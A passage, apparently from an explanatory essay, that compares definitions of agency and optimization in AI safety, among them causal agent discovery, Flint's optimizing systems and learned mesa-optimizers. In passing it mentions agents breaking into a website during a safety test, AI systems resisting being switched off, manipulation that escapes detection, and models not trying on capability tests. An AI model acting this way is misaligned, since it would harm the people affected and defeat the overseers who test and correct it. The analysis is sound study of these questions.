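3. Take each arrow that runs from the mechanism of some variable W to the mechanism of another variable V. Cut W off from everything it affects. If V's mechanism still responds, the system may value W for its own sake and not as a means to something else.
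4. Separately, cut V off from everything it affects. If V's mechanism stops responding, it was responding for the sake of V's effects.
5. If an arrow passes both tests, label V a decision and W a utility. Decisions and utilities that such arrows connect belong to the same agent.

If someone handed out cheese by tossing a coin, the mouse's position would no longer affect whether it got any. The mouse would then stop adjusting to the ice, which shows that its position was only a means to the cheese. The cheese affects nothing further in the diagram, so there is no effect to cut, and the mouse goes on adjusting to where the cheese is likely to be. But if someone carries the mouse to a random square whatever direction it chooses, it has no reason to adjust to anything. The method therefore labels the direction a decision and the cheese a utility.

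Separating means from ends in this way would help explain the Hugging Face break-in, because no log of the original incident could show whether the break-in was a means or an end. An investigator could give the same agents a version of the safety test in which breaking in cannot help, and make sure they know it. If they stop attacking the site, the break-in was a means of passing the test. If they keep attacking it, and change tactics when its defences change, the break-in has become a goal in itself.

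Kenton and colleagues use the method to find a gap in a proposal for safer recommendation systems. A recommendation system might nudge people towards extreme views because extreme users' clicks are easier to predict. In 2021 Tom Everitt, who also co-wrote *Discovering Agents*, and others proposed rewarding the system for the clicks that a model of the user predicts, instead of real clicks. They argued from a causal diagram that the system would then have no incentive to change anyone's opinions. But developers usually train the user model on past clicks. If people reacted differently to recommendations, the model would be different, and so would the system's policy. This suggests that the system does influence opinions in a goal-directed way, which the original diagram did not show.

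### What the theorems guarantee

The central theorem is that the method finds every decision and utility, and assigns each to the right agent, if the real system meets five assumptions.

1. Each connected group of decisions and utilities belongs to a single agent.
2. Every agent makes the best available choice in every situation, whatever the experimenters have changed.
3. An agent that is indifferent between several policies always picks the same one, so it never switches without a reason.
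4. Only decisions have mechanisms that respond for the sake of their effects.
5. Experimenters can make any variable depend on its causes in any way they like.

Two further theorems concern translation between the diagram with mechanisms and a game diagram, which marks decisions and utilities directly. Under the same assumptions, translating a game diagram into a diagram with mechanisms and back recovers the original. Starting instead with a diagram with mechanisms requires an extra condition, because it can contain information that a game diagram leaves out.

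This guarantee is narrower than the title *Discovering Agents* suggests. It says that experiments can find the agents in a system made up of ideal agents. It does not establish that whatever the method labels an agent in a messier system is one, and no real mouse or firm satisfies assumption 2. Without all the assumptions, the method can still detect a decision if the experimenters include the right variables and can change the agent's best choice in a way the agent can respond to, but it may also produce false positives. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *Discovering Agents (Abstract Reprint)*, state the claim more cautiously than in 2022, adding "given a set of variables and under certain assumptions".

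Kenton and colleagues also show what goes wrong when assumption 1 fails. If a robot helps a person and both have the same utility, the method identifies one agent instead of two. Presumably it would also merge hundreds of software agents that share a goal. The other failure looks worse for AI safety. Suppose Ann's choice affects only Bob's payoff, while Bob's choice affects Ann's. Ann can still choose her policy to influence what Bob does, as people do when they make threats, but the method classifies her choice as chance. It could therefore miss an AI system that achieves its goal only by manipulating someone else.

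### The thermostat and its designer

Suppose someone connects a thermostat to a cooler instead of a heater. When the room gets cold, the thermostat still switches the machine on, and the room gets colder. The thermostat is not an agent by this definition, because it follows the same rule even though its action now has the opposite effect. It does meet the feedback definition of 1943, because it responds to the temperature.

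However, if the designers had known about the cooler, they would probably have built a different thermostat. The thermostat and the process that created it therefore adapt as a combined system, which Kenton and colleagues count as an agent. They treat a network trained by reinforcement learning the same way. Its weights are frozen after training, so it follows the same policy even if its actions start to have different effects, but retraining it in the changed environment would produce a different policy. They therefore count the network plus its training process as an agent, but generally not the network alone. They regard this as an insight, because simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that made them.

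Roman Leventov, in a critique of Kenton and colleagues, objects that most readers think of agents as physical systems and would find it odd to count an object plus the history of its design as an agent. Including that history also makes the definition very broad. A paperweight and its designer would together count as an agent, because the designer would make a heavier one for a draughty office. In the comments on a post by Kenton and colleagues, Everitt suggests distinguishing systems that inherit their agency from "proper agents". A thermostat inherits its agency from its designers and a spinal reflex from evolution, but a proper agent, such as a human being, can adapt to a new environment without being redesigned or evolving again. He calls his thoughts on this half-developed, but the argument for AI risk needs something like this distinction, since paperweights are harmless partly because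 they do not redesign themselves.

This definition can also attribute the wrong goal to the network. Langosco's system collected keys and ignored the chests, but if developers had retrained it in the new setting with the same reward, it would presumably have learned to open chests there too. By this definition, the system plus its training process therefore has the goal of opening chests, as the developers wanted. Knowing that goal doesn't help much in predicting what the finished network will do when nobody is retraining it.

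### Language models that adapt without retraining

Language models usually run with frozen weights, so if the paper's definition is taken literally, a language model alone would not be an agent either. Yet these models adapt within a conversation. If someone tells a coding agent that a command now deletes files instead of saving them, it will normally stop using the command. Whether its policy has changed is debatable. A policy in Levine's sense takes the whole history as input, and the history now includes a warning, so the same policy produces a different action. But by that standard people never change their policies either, since one could in principle list what a person would do after every possible life history. For the causal definition to work, "policy" has to mean the rule a system is currently following, which experience can change.

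*Efficient Test-Time Adaptation through Human-Agent Interaction* (2026) writes a language-model agent's policy as π_θ(*a* | *o*, *c*), where θ is the model's weights, *a* the action, *o* the observation and *c* the context, which is the text the model is given as input. The context includes a memory of facts and preferences and a library of procedures. When the agent updates these, the paper calls the result an adapted policy, even though the weights have not changed. According to *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (2026), agents with memory keep their weights frozen and bring notes from earlier attempts into the context. This form of learning is limited because different experiences must share limited space in the context.

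Whether a language model passes the test depends on what one includes in the system. The weights alone do not adapt, but the weights together with the conversation and any saved notes do, without retraining. *OLIVIA* (2026) is a harder case. It keeps the language model frozen and adds a small decision layer that learns from feedback which actions work. That layer holds what the system learns from one task to the next, so testing only the language model would miss it.

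Researchers disagree about how much agency this gives language models. In a later post in the series *Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AGI*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues use Dennett's distinction between agents that adapt by evolution, experience, planning and learning from others. They think language models probably belong in the last and highest group, because people can teach them things in a prompt and they learn a great deal from human writing during training. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) also makes adaptation a condition of agency and excludes the thermostat. But it contrasts language models, which it describes as working from correlations between prompts and responses, with self-driving cars, which use models of how their actions change things. That contrast fits a model that answers one prompt at a time better than an agent that runs a program, reads the error message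 and tries something else.

A change in behaviour alone does not establish a goal, though, since almost any change to a prompt changes what a language model writes. Step 4 of the method helps here. Suppose the coding agent learns that its commands go to a dummy system that ignores them. If it still refuses to use the command, it may be reacting to the word "deletes" rather than protecting the files.

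### Choices the method leaves open

The method depends on someone deciding which variables are mechanisms. MacDermott and colleagues, two of whom co-wrote *Discovering Agents*, object that the definition does not say how to decide. Suppose a mouse sees where the cheese is and goes there. One can describe the cheese's location as an ordinary variable that the mouse observes, or as a mechanism that its policy responds to. The causal structure is the same, but the method finds an agent only in the second description. Ryan Carey, in a comment on the post, asks whether a spinal reflex counts as a policy and doubts that such questions have objectively right answers.

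Everitt replies that repetition gives a natural way to separate mechanisms from other variables. When a learner plays the same game many times, its choice and the result vary from round to round, while its policy and the odds carry over, so these are the mechanisms. Kenton and colleagues show how this works for a program that repeatedly chooses between options with unknown payoffs. This way of separating them works best for slow learners. Leventov points out that people can change their policy after a single event, and that others may plan around this.

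The choice of variables also affects which things count as decisions and goals. Kenton and colleagues give the example of a thermometer. If the model includes the blueprint, the finished thermometer and the accuracy of its readings, then the blueprint is a decision and accuracy is the goal. Leaving out only the blueprint makes the thermometer the decision, and leaving out only accuracy makes it the goal. Each description is reasonable for some purpose. The number of agents can change too. Some learning systems have one part that predicts rewards and another that acts on the predictions, and these count as two agents in a detailed diagram but one in a coarser one. In the comments, Kenton says he expects the presence or absence of agency to stay the same under such changes, but he has not proved it.

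He also estimates there that the computing time grows with the square of the number of variables, but this counts only the pairs to test. For each pair, the published procedure may have to try every combination of settings of all the other variables. With 30 two-valued variables, that is 2^28, or about 268 million, combinations per pair. Everitt doesn't think this matters much. He values the definition because someone could run the experiment in principle, which gives an informal claim a precise meaning.

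The method gives a yes-or-no answer, but agency seems to come in degrees. *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (2025) also bases agency on adaptation, but treats a system as more of an agent the more robustly it adapts across many environments. The post in the *Causal Foundations* series proposes measuring how fast a system adapts, how well it performs afterwards, and which changes in its environment or its goals it can handle. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024) proves that a system that can handle enough of these changes must have learned an approximate causal model of its surroundings. Adaptation can be fast, as when a person who notices the cold puts on a coat, or slow, as when a species takes many generations to grow thicker fur. The speed matters a great deal for AI safety because developers have a chance to notice and intervene if a system can adapt only through retraining,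 but may not if it adapts in the middle of a task.

Finally, the test works only if the system learns about the change. Experimenters can tell a person about it, but a mouse needs repeated trials, and strictly speaking it would need infinitely many before anyone could be sure it had finished learning. If a system doesn't adapt, it may have no goal, or it may not have understood or believed what happened. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) illustrates the problem with an experiment on seven language models. Each model did the same task twice, such as writing an essay, under prompts that differed only in the stated consequences of success, such as how many lives it would save in a particular country. Judges who did not know the stated consequences then compared the two pieces of work. The paper's subtitle refers to a "utility-behavior gap", meaning that what the models prefer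 need not affect how well they work. This could mean that their preferences do not guide their actions, but a model might also doubt that an essay would save anyone's life, or it might already have been writing as well as it could.

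## Optimizers as physical processes that reach a small target from many starting points

The two definitions so far start with a system that someone has already separated from its surroundings, with observations going in and actions coming out. Another approach starts with results: AI safety researchers call a process optimization if it keeps producing outcomes that would be very unlikely by chance, even when they cannot identify what is doing the optimizing.

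### Optimization power

The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a unit for it in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). The measure needs a preference ordering, which ranks the possible outcomes from best to worst, and a baseline distribution, which gives the probability of each outcome if nothing is optimizing. One adds up the baseline probabilities of all the outcomes at least as good as the one that happened. If that share is *s*, then

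optimization power = −log₂ *s* bits

The best of 1,024 equally likely outcomes makes up 1/1,024 of the possibilities, so reaching it counts as 10 bits of optimization. Reaching a one-in-a-million outcome counts as 19.9 bits, and each additional bit halves the size of the target.

A row of ten light switches happens to have 1,024 settings, so it can show how much the two inputs matter:

| Preference | Baseline | Setting reached | Share at least as good | Bits |
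|---|---|---|---|---|
| More lights on | Each switch on half the time | All ten on | 1/1,024 | 10 |
| More lights on | Each switch on half the time | Nine on | 11/1,024 | 6.5 |
| First light on, the rest don't matter | Each switch on half the time | All ten on | 1/2 | 1 |
| Fewer lights on | Each switch on half the time | All ten on | 1 | 0 |
| More lights on | Each switch on 90% of the time | All ten on | 0.35 | 1.5 |

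A preference ordering can be chosen after the fact to make any outcome look like a goal. Any particular sequence of 30 coin tosses has about a one-in-a-billion chance of occurring, so anyone can credit the coin with 30 bits of optimization by supposing that a mind wanted exactly that sequence. Yudkowsky answers, much as Dennett would, that we should suppose such a mind only if doing so shortens the whole description of events.

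The baseline is harder to specify. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), a review of several proposed measures, assumes one, and a commenter objects that finding the right baseline is the entire problem. Getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert. A baseline that reflects this must already contain the facts about difficulty that the measure was supposed to supply. The review also shows that it is hard to account for how much better one outcome is than another. The second best of three equally likely outcomes scores 0.58 bits whether it is nearly as good as the best or barely better than the worst. One can weight outcomes by their utility above the worst possible outcome, but then adding a very bad outcome with zero probability can push the score arbitrarily close to zero.

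The measure also doesn't account for effort. Someone who tries a thousand random settings and keeps the best will probably score as high as someone who just turns on all the lights.

### Flint's optimizing systems

In *The ground of optimization* (2020), Alex Flint defines optimization by the process instead of the result. He considers a whole physical system, including whatever does the optimizing and whatever it works on. It is an optimizing system if it tends to move from any configuration in a large set, the basin of attraction, to a much smaller target set, even when something disturbs it on the way. A person who turns on all ten lights by luck scores 10 bits on Yudkowsky's measure. To apply Flint's definition, one would have to switch a few of the lights off and see whether they came back on.

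Flint's first example is a short program that computes the square root of two by finding the number *x* that minimizes (*x*² − 2)². It starts with a guess of 1, calculates the slope, takes a small step downhill and repeats. The first step moves the guess to 1.004, and after many more steps it settles at 1.41421. If someone pauses the program halfway and changes the guess to 5, it still reaches the same answer. Most programs would crash or produce nonsense if someone changed a variable mid-run.

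The basin is smaller than Flint suggests when he lets the guess start at any number. With his step size, a guess of −5 leads to minus the square root of two, a guess of 0 makes the program stop immediately, and a guess of 30 makes each step overshoot by more than the last. But he does say that all basins end somewhere, and that a system "dies" when something pushes it out of its basin.

His builders work in a sealed chamber with food, materials and a blueprint. If someone takes down a wall overnight, they rebuild it the next day. The system moves towards a house that matches the blueprint from a great many arrangements of people and bricks, as long as the builders are alive. Billiard balls in motion and satellites in orbit don't recover from disturbances in this way. Nudging one ball changes where they all come to rest, and a nudged satellite stays in its new orbit.

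A ball in a valley rolls to the bottom from anywhere on the slopes, so the ball and the valley together are an optimizing system. This is in effect the rolling rock from the six test cases, and Flint knowingly includes it, on the grounds that optimization comes in degrees and not every optimizing system is an agent. Adding a robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom leaves the target the same but lets the system withstand many more kinds of disturbance. If someone builds a barrier across the slope, for example, the robot can lift the ball over it. The robot also adds weak points, since cutting a wire may stop it, and reversing a sign in its code may make it carry the ball to the top of the hill.

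Flint imagines the tree in a sealed block of soil and air, 100 metres on each side. The target set contains every arrangement of the block's atoms in which the tree is fully grown. There are many such arrangements, but they are a tiny fraction of all the possible ones, most of which are a thin gas. Cutting off a branch changes which target arrangement the tree reaches, and even a tree felled at the base can sprout a new trunk.

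### What is gained and lost without a separate agent

Flint compares optimizing systems in three ways:

- Robustness is how many kinds of disturbance the system can absorb, and how large they can be.
- Duality is how far one can separate the part that optimizes from the part it works on. The robot and the ball come apart easily. The tree does not, because its DNA does nothing without the cells around it, and natural selection, which produced the tree, is not what makes this one grow.
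- Retargetability is whether a microscopic change can give the system a new target and leave it just as robust. Changing a few memory cells is enough for the robot. For the tree, someone would have to edit the DNA in all of its cells, and for the ball no such change exists.

Retargetability is closest to what people usually mean by having a goal, and Flint suggests that it may indicate something like an agent. It also matters for safety, because when a system's target is stored in a few memory cells, developers can correct it, but an intruder or a bug can also change it.

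Treating the system as a whole avoids some questions that have no good answer. The AI safety researcher Daniel Filan asked whether a person's liver is an optimizer for making money, since the person would earn nothing without it. Flint replies that the person and the economy together form an optimizing system, and that the liver is a necessary part of it. Asking which part does the optimizing is then like asking whether the planet or the star does the orbiting. Filan thinks the liver does optimize, because it keeps the body's chemistry steady, but not for income. Flint could agree by treating the liver and the blood as a separate system, though someone would have to choose that boundary.

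The definition doesn't specify which part of a system is the agent, and people who worry about an AI system usually want to know what to inspect, retrain or switch off. The agent isn't always the most fragile part. Small changes break the robot more easily than they break the ball, but in a comment on the post, the AI safety researcher John Wentworth points out that a well-built AI would survive broken servers, corrupted data and even minor bugs in its own code, and would still be the part that optimizes. Flint agrees that this test, duality, is a poor one for AI.

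Richard Ngo raises a related difficulty there. Flicking a switch is a tiny change, but it can turn a powerful optimizing system into one that does nothing. He argues that one must already know which part of the system is optimizing to decide which disturbances count as small. He would rather define an optimizer by the computation it performs, such as planning towards a goal.

### Old mathematics, one-step solvers and small targets

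Flint's target sets are what mathematicians have long called attractors. In dynamical systems theory, an attractor is a set of states that a system tends towards from a wide range of starting points, and Flint acknowledges that his idea is very close to it. His clause about disturbances adds little, because a disturbed system that remains inside the basin will still reach the target by definition. Any value in the definition must therefore come from what people can do with it.

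The definition may also leave out some obvious optimizers. A program can find the lowest point of a simple curve by working out the formula for the slope and solving for where the slope is zero. It never holds a worse answer that it then improves. Wentworth raised this case and asks why such a program should not count. Flint replies that solvers of this sort are rare in practice, since even the quadratic formula contains a square root, which a computer finds by repeated approximation. Wentworth answers that these loops solve sub-problems whose objectives differ from the whole program's. If an AI system reasoned in this way, giving every loop the right target would not guarantee that the whole system had the right target.

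Another commenter tries to save the definition by counting the contents of the computer's memory before the program runs as the starting configuration. The program then moves the memory from any contents to the one correct answer. But Wentworth points out that every program that always prints the same output does this too, and the commenter accepts that all of these programs would then be optimizers.

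Flint does not say how small the target must be. A critic in the thread imagines adding dummy variables that a system resets to zero at each step. Each added variable enlarges the basin but not the target, so the system looks like a stronger optimizer. A less artificial case is a metal bar, whose temperature evens out from almost any starting pattern. Ngo asks about a big black hole at the center of a galaxy, an example he credits to Ramana Kumar. Flint accepts that this is an optimizing system and says that his definition is therefore not yet a good account of agency.

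Ngo and Rohin Shah would replace the target set with a utility function and ask whether the system reliably moves towards higher values. This would also cover goals that have no end point, such as travelling as fast as possible. Flint worries that every system moves up *some* ordering, so the definition would again admit trivial goals. He says that a target set allows one to measure the degree of optimization by the size of the set relative to the basin. Later in the discussion he comes to think that an ordering might also work, if someone could find a similar measure for it. The ratio of target to basin is very like Yudkowsky's share of outcomes, and one must again decide how to count the possibilities.

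The choice of target matters at least as much as its size. Aryeh Englander posted comments in the thread from a colleague at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, who uses Flint's satellite to show this. Drag slowly brings a satellite down, so if the target is a heap of wreckage on the ground, the satellite is an optimizing system and the rockets that correct its orbit are a disturbance. If the target is for the satellite to stay in its assigned orbit, the rockets are part of the optimizing system and the drag is the disturbance.

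### The bottle cap

In 2018 Filan used a bottle cap to test definitions of optimization. A cap keeps water inside the bottle, a very small part of the space the water could otherwise occupy. If optimizing means making a small set of outcomes far more likely, then the cap is an optimizer, which seems absurd.

Flint's definition excludes a capped bottle of water, because the water starts in the target set and stays there. A molecule placed outside the bottle has no tendency to go back in. Englander's colleague objects that this relies on a convenient choice of basin, which could just as well include water anywhere in a sealed room. With an ordinary cap, water outside the bottle still would not go in, so the system would still not count as an optimizer. But with a cap that lets molecules through only inward, all the water would eventually end up in the bottle, and the bottle, cap and room would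 be an optimizing system. The colleague concludes that one should always start with a basin larger than the target and judge the system by how it behaves from there.

This seems right, and it shows that Flint's definition includes systems without agency. When asked about a container that gathers evaporated water into its centre, he says it would be an optimizing system but, like the rolling ball, has nothing resembling agency.

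### Optimization without learning

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on mathematical theories of agents, thinks this gap is the main problem. Her review of Flint's post won a prize in the *2020 Review* held by LessWrong, the forum where he published it. Kosoy finds the definition useful but not especially new, so she judges it by its applications. She argues that it leaves out an essential property of AI.

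Kosoy describes agency as optimization plus learning. An optimizing system steers one particular world towards an outcome, while an agent can steer any of a class of worlds without knowing in advance which one it is in. She finds this requirement to handle many possible worlds in reinforcement learning theory and in several formal definitions of intelligence.

She thinks that leaving it out would make the study of AI risk hopelessly broad. If the danger came from optimization alone, the subject would have to include pandemics, because bacteria optimize for infection, and runaway global warming, which optimizes for higher temperatures. It would even include the possibility of a particle accelerator setting off a collapse of the vacuum, since the resulting bubble would keep expanding. These risks need very different solutions, and looking for solutions to AI risk requires knowing what counts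 as AI risk.

Kosoy applies the same point to two of Flint's claims. Flint suggests that thinking in terms of optimizing systems avoids the paradoxes of treating an agent as something outside the physical world. Kosoy thinks most of the difficulty is in explaining what it means for a part of the world to learn about the rest, which a definition without learning doesn't address. Flint also describes optimizing systems as a narrower class than AI services, in Eric Drexler's sense, but a broader one than goal-directed agents. Kosoy asks for an example of an AI system that optimizes but is not an agent, and notes that Flint offers only a tree. She agrees that dangerous systems need not have been designed as agents, but thinks this is because agency can arise anyway and is hard to avoid in a system powerful enough to change the course of events.

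She also raises an objection she considers less important, that a target set divides states into good and bad while an agent's preferences usually come in degrees.

The examples of warming and the vacuum show that Flint's definition alone cannot pick out what is dangerous about AI. They do not refute him, because he never says that optimizing systems and agents are the same thing. Robustness captures part of what is missing, since a robot that can deal with obstacles its designers never thought of must be learning something about the valley. *Robust agents learn causal world models* proves a result of this kind. If "disturbance" includes changes to how the world responds, then a system robust to enough of them would satisfy Kosoy's definition too. Warming would still fail it, but the pandemic is less clear, because a population of bacteria can evolve resistance to a drug, which is a slow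 form of adaptation.

### The risk argument in terms of optimizing systems

Shah was more enthusiastic, and used a comment on the post to rebuild the case for AI risk out of Flint's concepts:

1. A task is an environment together with a target set, such as a workshop and the configurations in which it contains a finished chair.
2. A program solves the task if adding it to the environment produces an optimizing system for that target. It performs better the faster the system gets there and the more disturbances it withstands.
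3. A program's intelligence is more general the more tasks it can solve, the more varied they are, and the better it performs on them.
4. Artificial general intelligence is a program at least as general as a human being.

People will apply more general programs to more valuable tasks. These programs will also withstand more kinds of disturbance, including attempts to turn them off. People might therefore end up with a powerful optimizing system whose target they did not want. Shah adds that this tends to be bad because value is fragile, meaning that a target only slightly different from what people care about may leave out most of it.

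The argument does not depend on whether the program wants anything, because a system that gets round its off switch is just as hard to stop with or without a motive. Shah also liked that, under this definition, one tests a system by disturbing it, since he had already argued that any account of goal-directed behaviour must cover new situations.

His definitions still need revision. An accounting program and an accountant together form an optimizing system for correct accounts, so the definitions count the program as an optimizing AI. Shah suggests requiring that the system reach its target whatever the human does. Flint adds that someone must give a program its task. For example, a robot that can put a vase anywhere needs the coordinates of the right place, and strictly speaking, a robot with different coordinates in its memory is a different object.

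Shah could not express intent alignment, which concerns whether an AI system is trying to do what its users want, because Flint deliberately left trying, motivation and goals out of his framework. Shah counts this as a drawback. He also could not define outer alignment, which concerns whether developers train a system on the right objective, but he took this as a sign that the idea matters less than people think. Shah's version implies that deep learning would reach general intelligence by producing a system that itself optimizes, but it implies little about what that system would aim at.

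Flint suggests that a system with good intentions might be one that helps its user in most benign environments but can fail when something unlikely goes wrong. He concedes that this misses the point of the idea, which is to look inside the system and understand its goals. In Shah's example of what an outside view leaves out, he could lock puppies in cages but would not, so someone who only watched his behaviour could not tell that he was able to. Developers who test a model for dangerous abilities face the same problem, because a model that fails a task may be unable to do it or may not be trying.

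### Formal definitions since 2025

Researchers have not agreed on a formal definition, according to *Defining optimization*, a page on the wiki of Alex Altair's research group, Dovetail. The group wants one because it hopes to turn arguments about AI risk into theorems, as Dovetail's *Our research agenda* explains. Dovetail's *Optimization* gives working terms. An optimizing system is one whose states move up a given ordering over time. If its states have locations, one may be able to trace the optimization to a particular region, and that region is the optimizer. So the group keeps Flint's whole system but leaves room for an agent inside it. (Altair uses "optimization power" for optimization per unit of time, by analogy with power in physics, so his term does not mean what Yudkowsky's does.)

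Dovetail accepts that simple attractors are optimizers, and calls the more interesting class of optimizers "agents". A system might optimize very strongly along a few dimensions of the world and not at all along the others, as a chess program works only on the position of the pieces. Dovetail's *Domain-limited optimization* speculates that people could safely build very powerful optimizers of this kind. The difficulty is presumably keeping them within their domain, since money, computers and human help are useful in almost any domain.

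Flint describes an optimizing system as physically closed, which conflicts with the reversibility of the basic laws of physics. Under reversible laws, two different exact states of a closed system can never turn into the same state, so the system cannot go from many possible exact states to fewer. Flint considered adding a power source or a time limit to his definition. A time limit does not help, because reversibility holds over any length of time. In *algorithmic thermodynamics and three types of optimization*, Daniel C (2025) uses Aram Ebtekar's work to develop a better answer, which is that only part of a system can converge and the information lost from that part must go somewhere else.

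Suppose someone finds ten switches in random positions and turns them all on. The switches no longer hold the ten bits of information about their old positions. Those bits may go into the surroundings as waste heat, or into the person's memory if the person looks at each switch first. If the person already knew the positions, the switches held only a second copy of that information, and removing it need not increase disorder anywhere.

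Daniel C also proposes measuring the disorder of a state by the length of the shortest program that can generate a description of it, which does not depend on anyone's beliefs. This gives an objective meaning to how much optimizing a system *could* do. It partly answers the complaint that Yudkowsky's bits depend on what the observer expects, though it does not identify the target.

Other recent definitions bring back the division between agent and environment that Flint removed. *A Framework for Objective-Driven Dynamical Stochastic Fields* (2025) describes two entities that influence each other at random. One is objective-driven if, among the rules of motion open to it, it follows one that minimises an objective. The paper treats this entity as the agent and the other as the environment, which supplies the objective.

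*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) defines an optimizer as a mathematical function, without reference to a physical process. The function takes a starting distribution over states, a target function that scores them and an amount of optimizing power, and returns a new distribution. In an example with four states, zero power changes nothing, and at a power of 10 only the highest-scoring state has become more likely. Another optimizer in the paper puts all the probability on a best state immediately, so Wentworth's one-step solver is no longer a problem. With this definition, the paper can state precisely the premise that Shah borrowed. It calls a target function catastrophic if every optimizer, as its power increases, would bring the expected value for humans below a chosen level. But an engineer can't use the definition to determine whether a given machine is an optimizer,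 which is what Flint's disturbances were for.

Some of Dovetail's work has moved on to what an agent must contain. *Upcoming Dovetail fellow talks & discussion* (2026) includes a talk on extending a proof that general agents contain world-models, and another arguing that robust policies must have non-trivial structure.

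## Agents as systems with goals, plans and a world-model inside them

None of the definitions so far requires looking inside the system. People can therefore apply them to a sealed machine, but what they learn may not hold in new conditions. Suppose two robots carry parcels around a warehouse. One has stored a route for every pair of shelves, and the other works out each route from a map. They make exactly the same moves as long as the layout doesn't change. If someone blocks an aisle, the robot with stored routes drives into the barrier, while the robot with the map goes round it.

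Testers would have found this out if they had thought of blocking an aisle. But nobody can think of every change, and some tests are too dangerous to run, such as giving an AI system real power to see what it does. Someone who looks inside the robots can tell which one plans before anything goes wrong.

### Learned optimizers

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gives the best-known definition of this kind. A system is an optimizer if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score well on an objective that is "explicitly represented within the system". Whether something is an optimizer therefore depends on the algorithm it runs, not on what it achieves. Filan's bottle cap is not an optimizer under this definition because it runs no algorithm. The optimizer was the person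 who searched for a good way to keep water in a bottle.

Training a neural network also counts as optimization, because it searches through possible settings of the network's weights for ones that score well. The trained network usually isn't an optimizer itself. An image classifier, for example, doesn't search for anything when it labels a picture. If a trained network does search, Hubinger and colleagues call it a mesa-optimizer, or learned optimizer. Its objective may differ from the training objective, and they call the task of making the two match "inner alignment". They compare training to evolution, which selected organisms for passing on their genes. Plants just follow rules that evolution selected, but humans make their own plans, and some plan not to have children.

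In their example of a mismatch, developers reward an agent for reaching doors in mazes where every door happens to be red. Seeking doors and seeking red things earn the same reward throughout training. In a new maze with blue doors and some red objects, an agent that learned to seek red things will competently navigate to one. It still has the skill it learned in training, but uses it to pursue a goal its developers did not intend.

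The definition also excludes things that have goals only in a trivial sense. Hubinger and colleagues call a goal inferred from behaviour a "behavioral objective", and accept that arguably everything has one, including bricks. Unlike a brick, a learned optimizer also has an objective that it uses to compute its outputs.

AlphaGo's policy network is an agent under Orseau and colleagues' prediction-based definition. Under this definition, it isn't an optimizer if it maps positions to moves by stored patterns, without searching. But a network may have learned to search even if its programmers wrote no search into it. *Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) cites evidence from Jenner and colleagues that a chess-playing network learned to look ahead. So nobody can apply the optimizer definition to such a network without examining its internal workings.

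Search may also not be the right thing to look for. Hubinger and colleagues assume that a system that searches will have a coherent objective, but say in a footnote that search may be neither necessary nor sufficient for this. A network that follows stored rules instead of searching might push towards one outcome just as persistently if the rules are good enough. A program that looks through three file names for the shortest is an optimizer by this definition, but it is harmless.

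Ngo also objects that it is hard to say what, if anything, a human brain represents "explicitly". He adds that the definition puts human planners in the same class as gradient descent, the usual method for training neural networks, which only takes small steps in whatever direction looks better.

### Agency as a profile

Ngo keeps the idea of looking at how a system thinks, but replaces the single test with six traits, each of which comes in degrees:

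| Trait | What it involves | A system that has it | A system that lacks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-awareness | Understanding that one is part of the world and that one's behaviour affects it | A dog, to some extent | A physics model that has learned only from third-person data |
| Planning | Considering many sequences of actions, including long ones | A chess engine | A calculator |
| Consequentialism | Choosing between plans by the value of their outcomes | A satnav that reroutes drivers around traffic | A person who keeps a promise whatever comes of it |
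| Scale | Taking account of effects that are far away or far in the future | A campaigner working for results a century from now | A chess engine, which considers only the board |
| Coherence | Working as a whole towards the plan one judges best | A team whose members share one aim | A person torn between a diet and a cake |
| Flexibility | Changing plans when circumstances change | A driver who turns back at a closed road | A wasp that restarts a fixed routine whenever someone interrupts it |

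A system can have some of these traits without others. A chess engine plans far better than any person, but it plans only chess moves, which is presumably why nobody worries about it. Similarly, Ngo thinks a system could answer questions very well without planning or consequentialism. A group can also have these traits. Several AI systems might together develop a plan that none of them could revise alone, which would make the group more flexible than its members.

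Ngo offers the list as a starting point and doesn't claim it is precise or complete. He also doesn't explain how to measure "scale" in a network with billions of weights, so people would probably rely on watching what the system does instead.

The philosopher Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, grades systems on five dimensions:

- Goal-directedness begins with a bacterium that avoids harmful substances. At this level Dung follows Dennett and asks only whether attributing a goal helps with prediction.
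- Autonomy is acting without someone else's prompting and, at higher levels, relying on learning more than on built-in knowledge.
- Efficacy is affecting the world without someone else's help.
- Planning requires having learned that some outcomes are worth reaching because of what they make possible later.
- Intentionality is acting for reasons, which for Dung may require being able to reflect on those reasons.

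Only the lower end of the goal-directedness scale depends on behaviour alone. At the upper end, a system must represent the value of an outcome separately from which actions lead to it, and use both to choose an action. A system that works by habit instead stores the value of the action itself. This is the usual explanation for why the rats kept pressing a lever after the food had lost its appeal. Their behaviour is therefore evidence about what is inside them, and the same kind of experiment could be run on a machine.

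Dung counts one system as more of an agent than another only if it scores at least as high on every dimension and higher on some, so many pairs can't be ranked. For example, a person with locked-in syndrome, who can communicate only by moving their eyes, scores far higher than a robot vacuum cleaner on planning and intentionality but lower on efficacy.

According to Dung, a plain language model has neither autonomy nor efficacy, because it runs only when prompted and produces only text. But developers can give it some of both by running it in a loop with tools, without changing its weights. Autonomy and efficacy, two of Dung's five dimensions of agency, therefore depend partly on the software around the model.

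*Agency in Humans and AI* (Chai and Railton, 2025), a University of Michigan working paper updated in July 2026, uses "agency" for a kind of process and "agent" for a system whose internal architecture makes it capable of that process. The architecture combines seven capacities: representing its surroundings and options, having goals, estimating the value of each option, choosing, planning and monitoring itself, learning when results differ from expectations, and doing all this without outside control. A system can have each capacity to a greater or lesser degree.

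A sponge larva has a low profile. It cannot plan, but it swims towards the light, dodges threats and finds a place on a reef to settle. A robot vacuum cleaner that learns a map of the room is at a similar level. A grain of sand in a current might follow the same path as the larva, but on this account it is not an agent, because nothing in it uses information or energy to get anywhere. A vacuum cleaner on its charger is still an agent, although it is not exercising agency. Chai and Railton also point out that most current AI agents contain several components, such as memory, planning and tools. The agent is then the whole assembly, so inspecting only the language model leaves out the rest of the agent.

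### Recovering a world-model from behaviour

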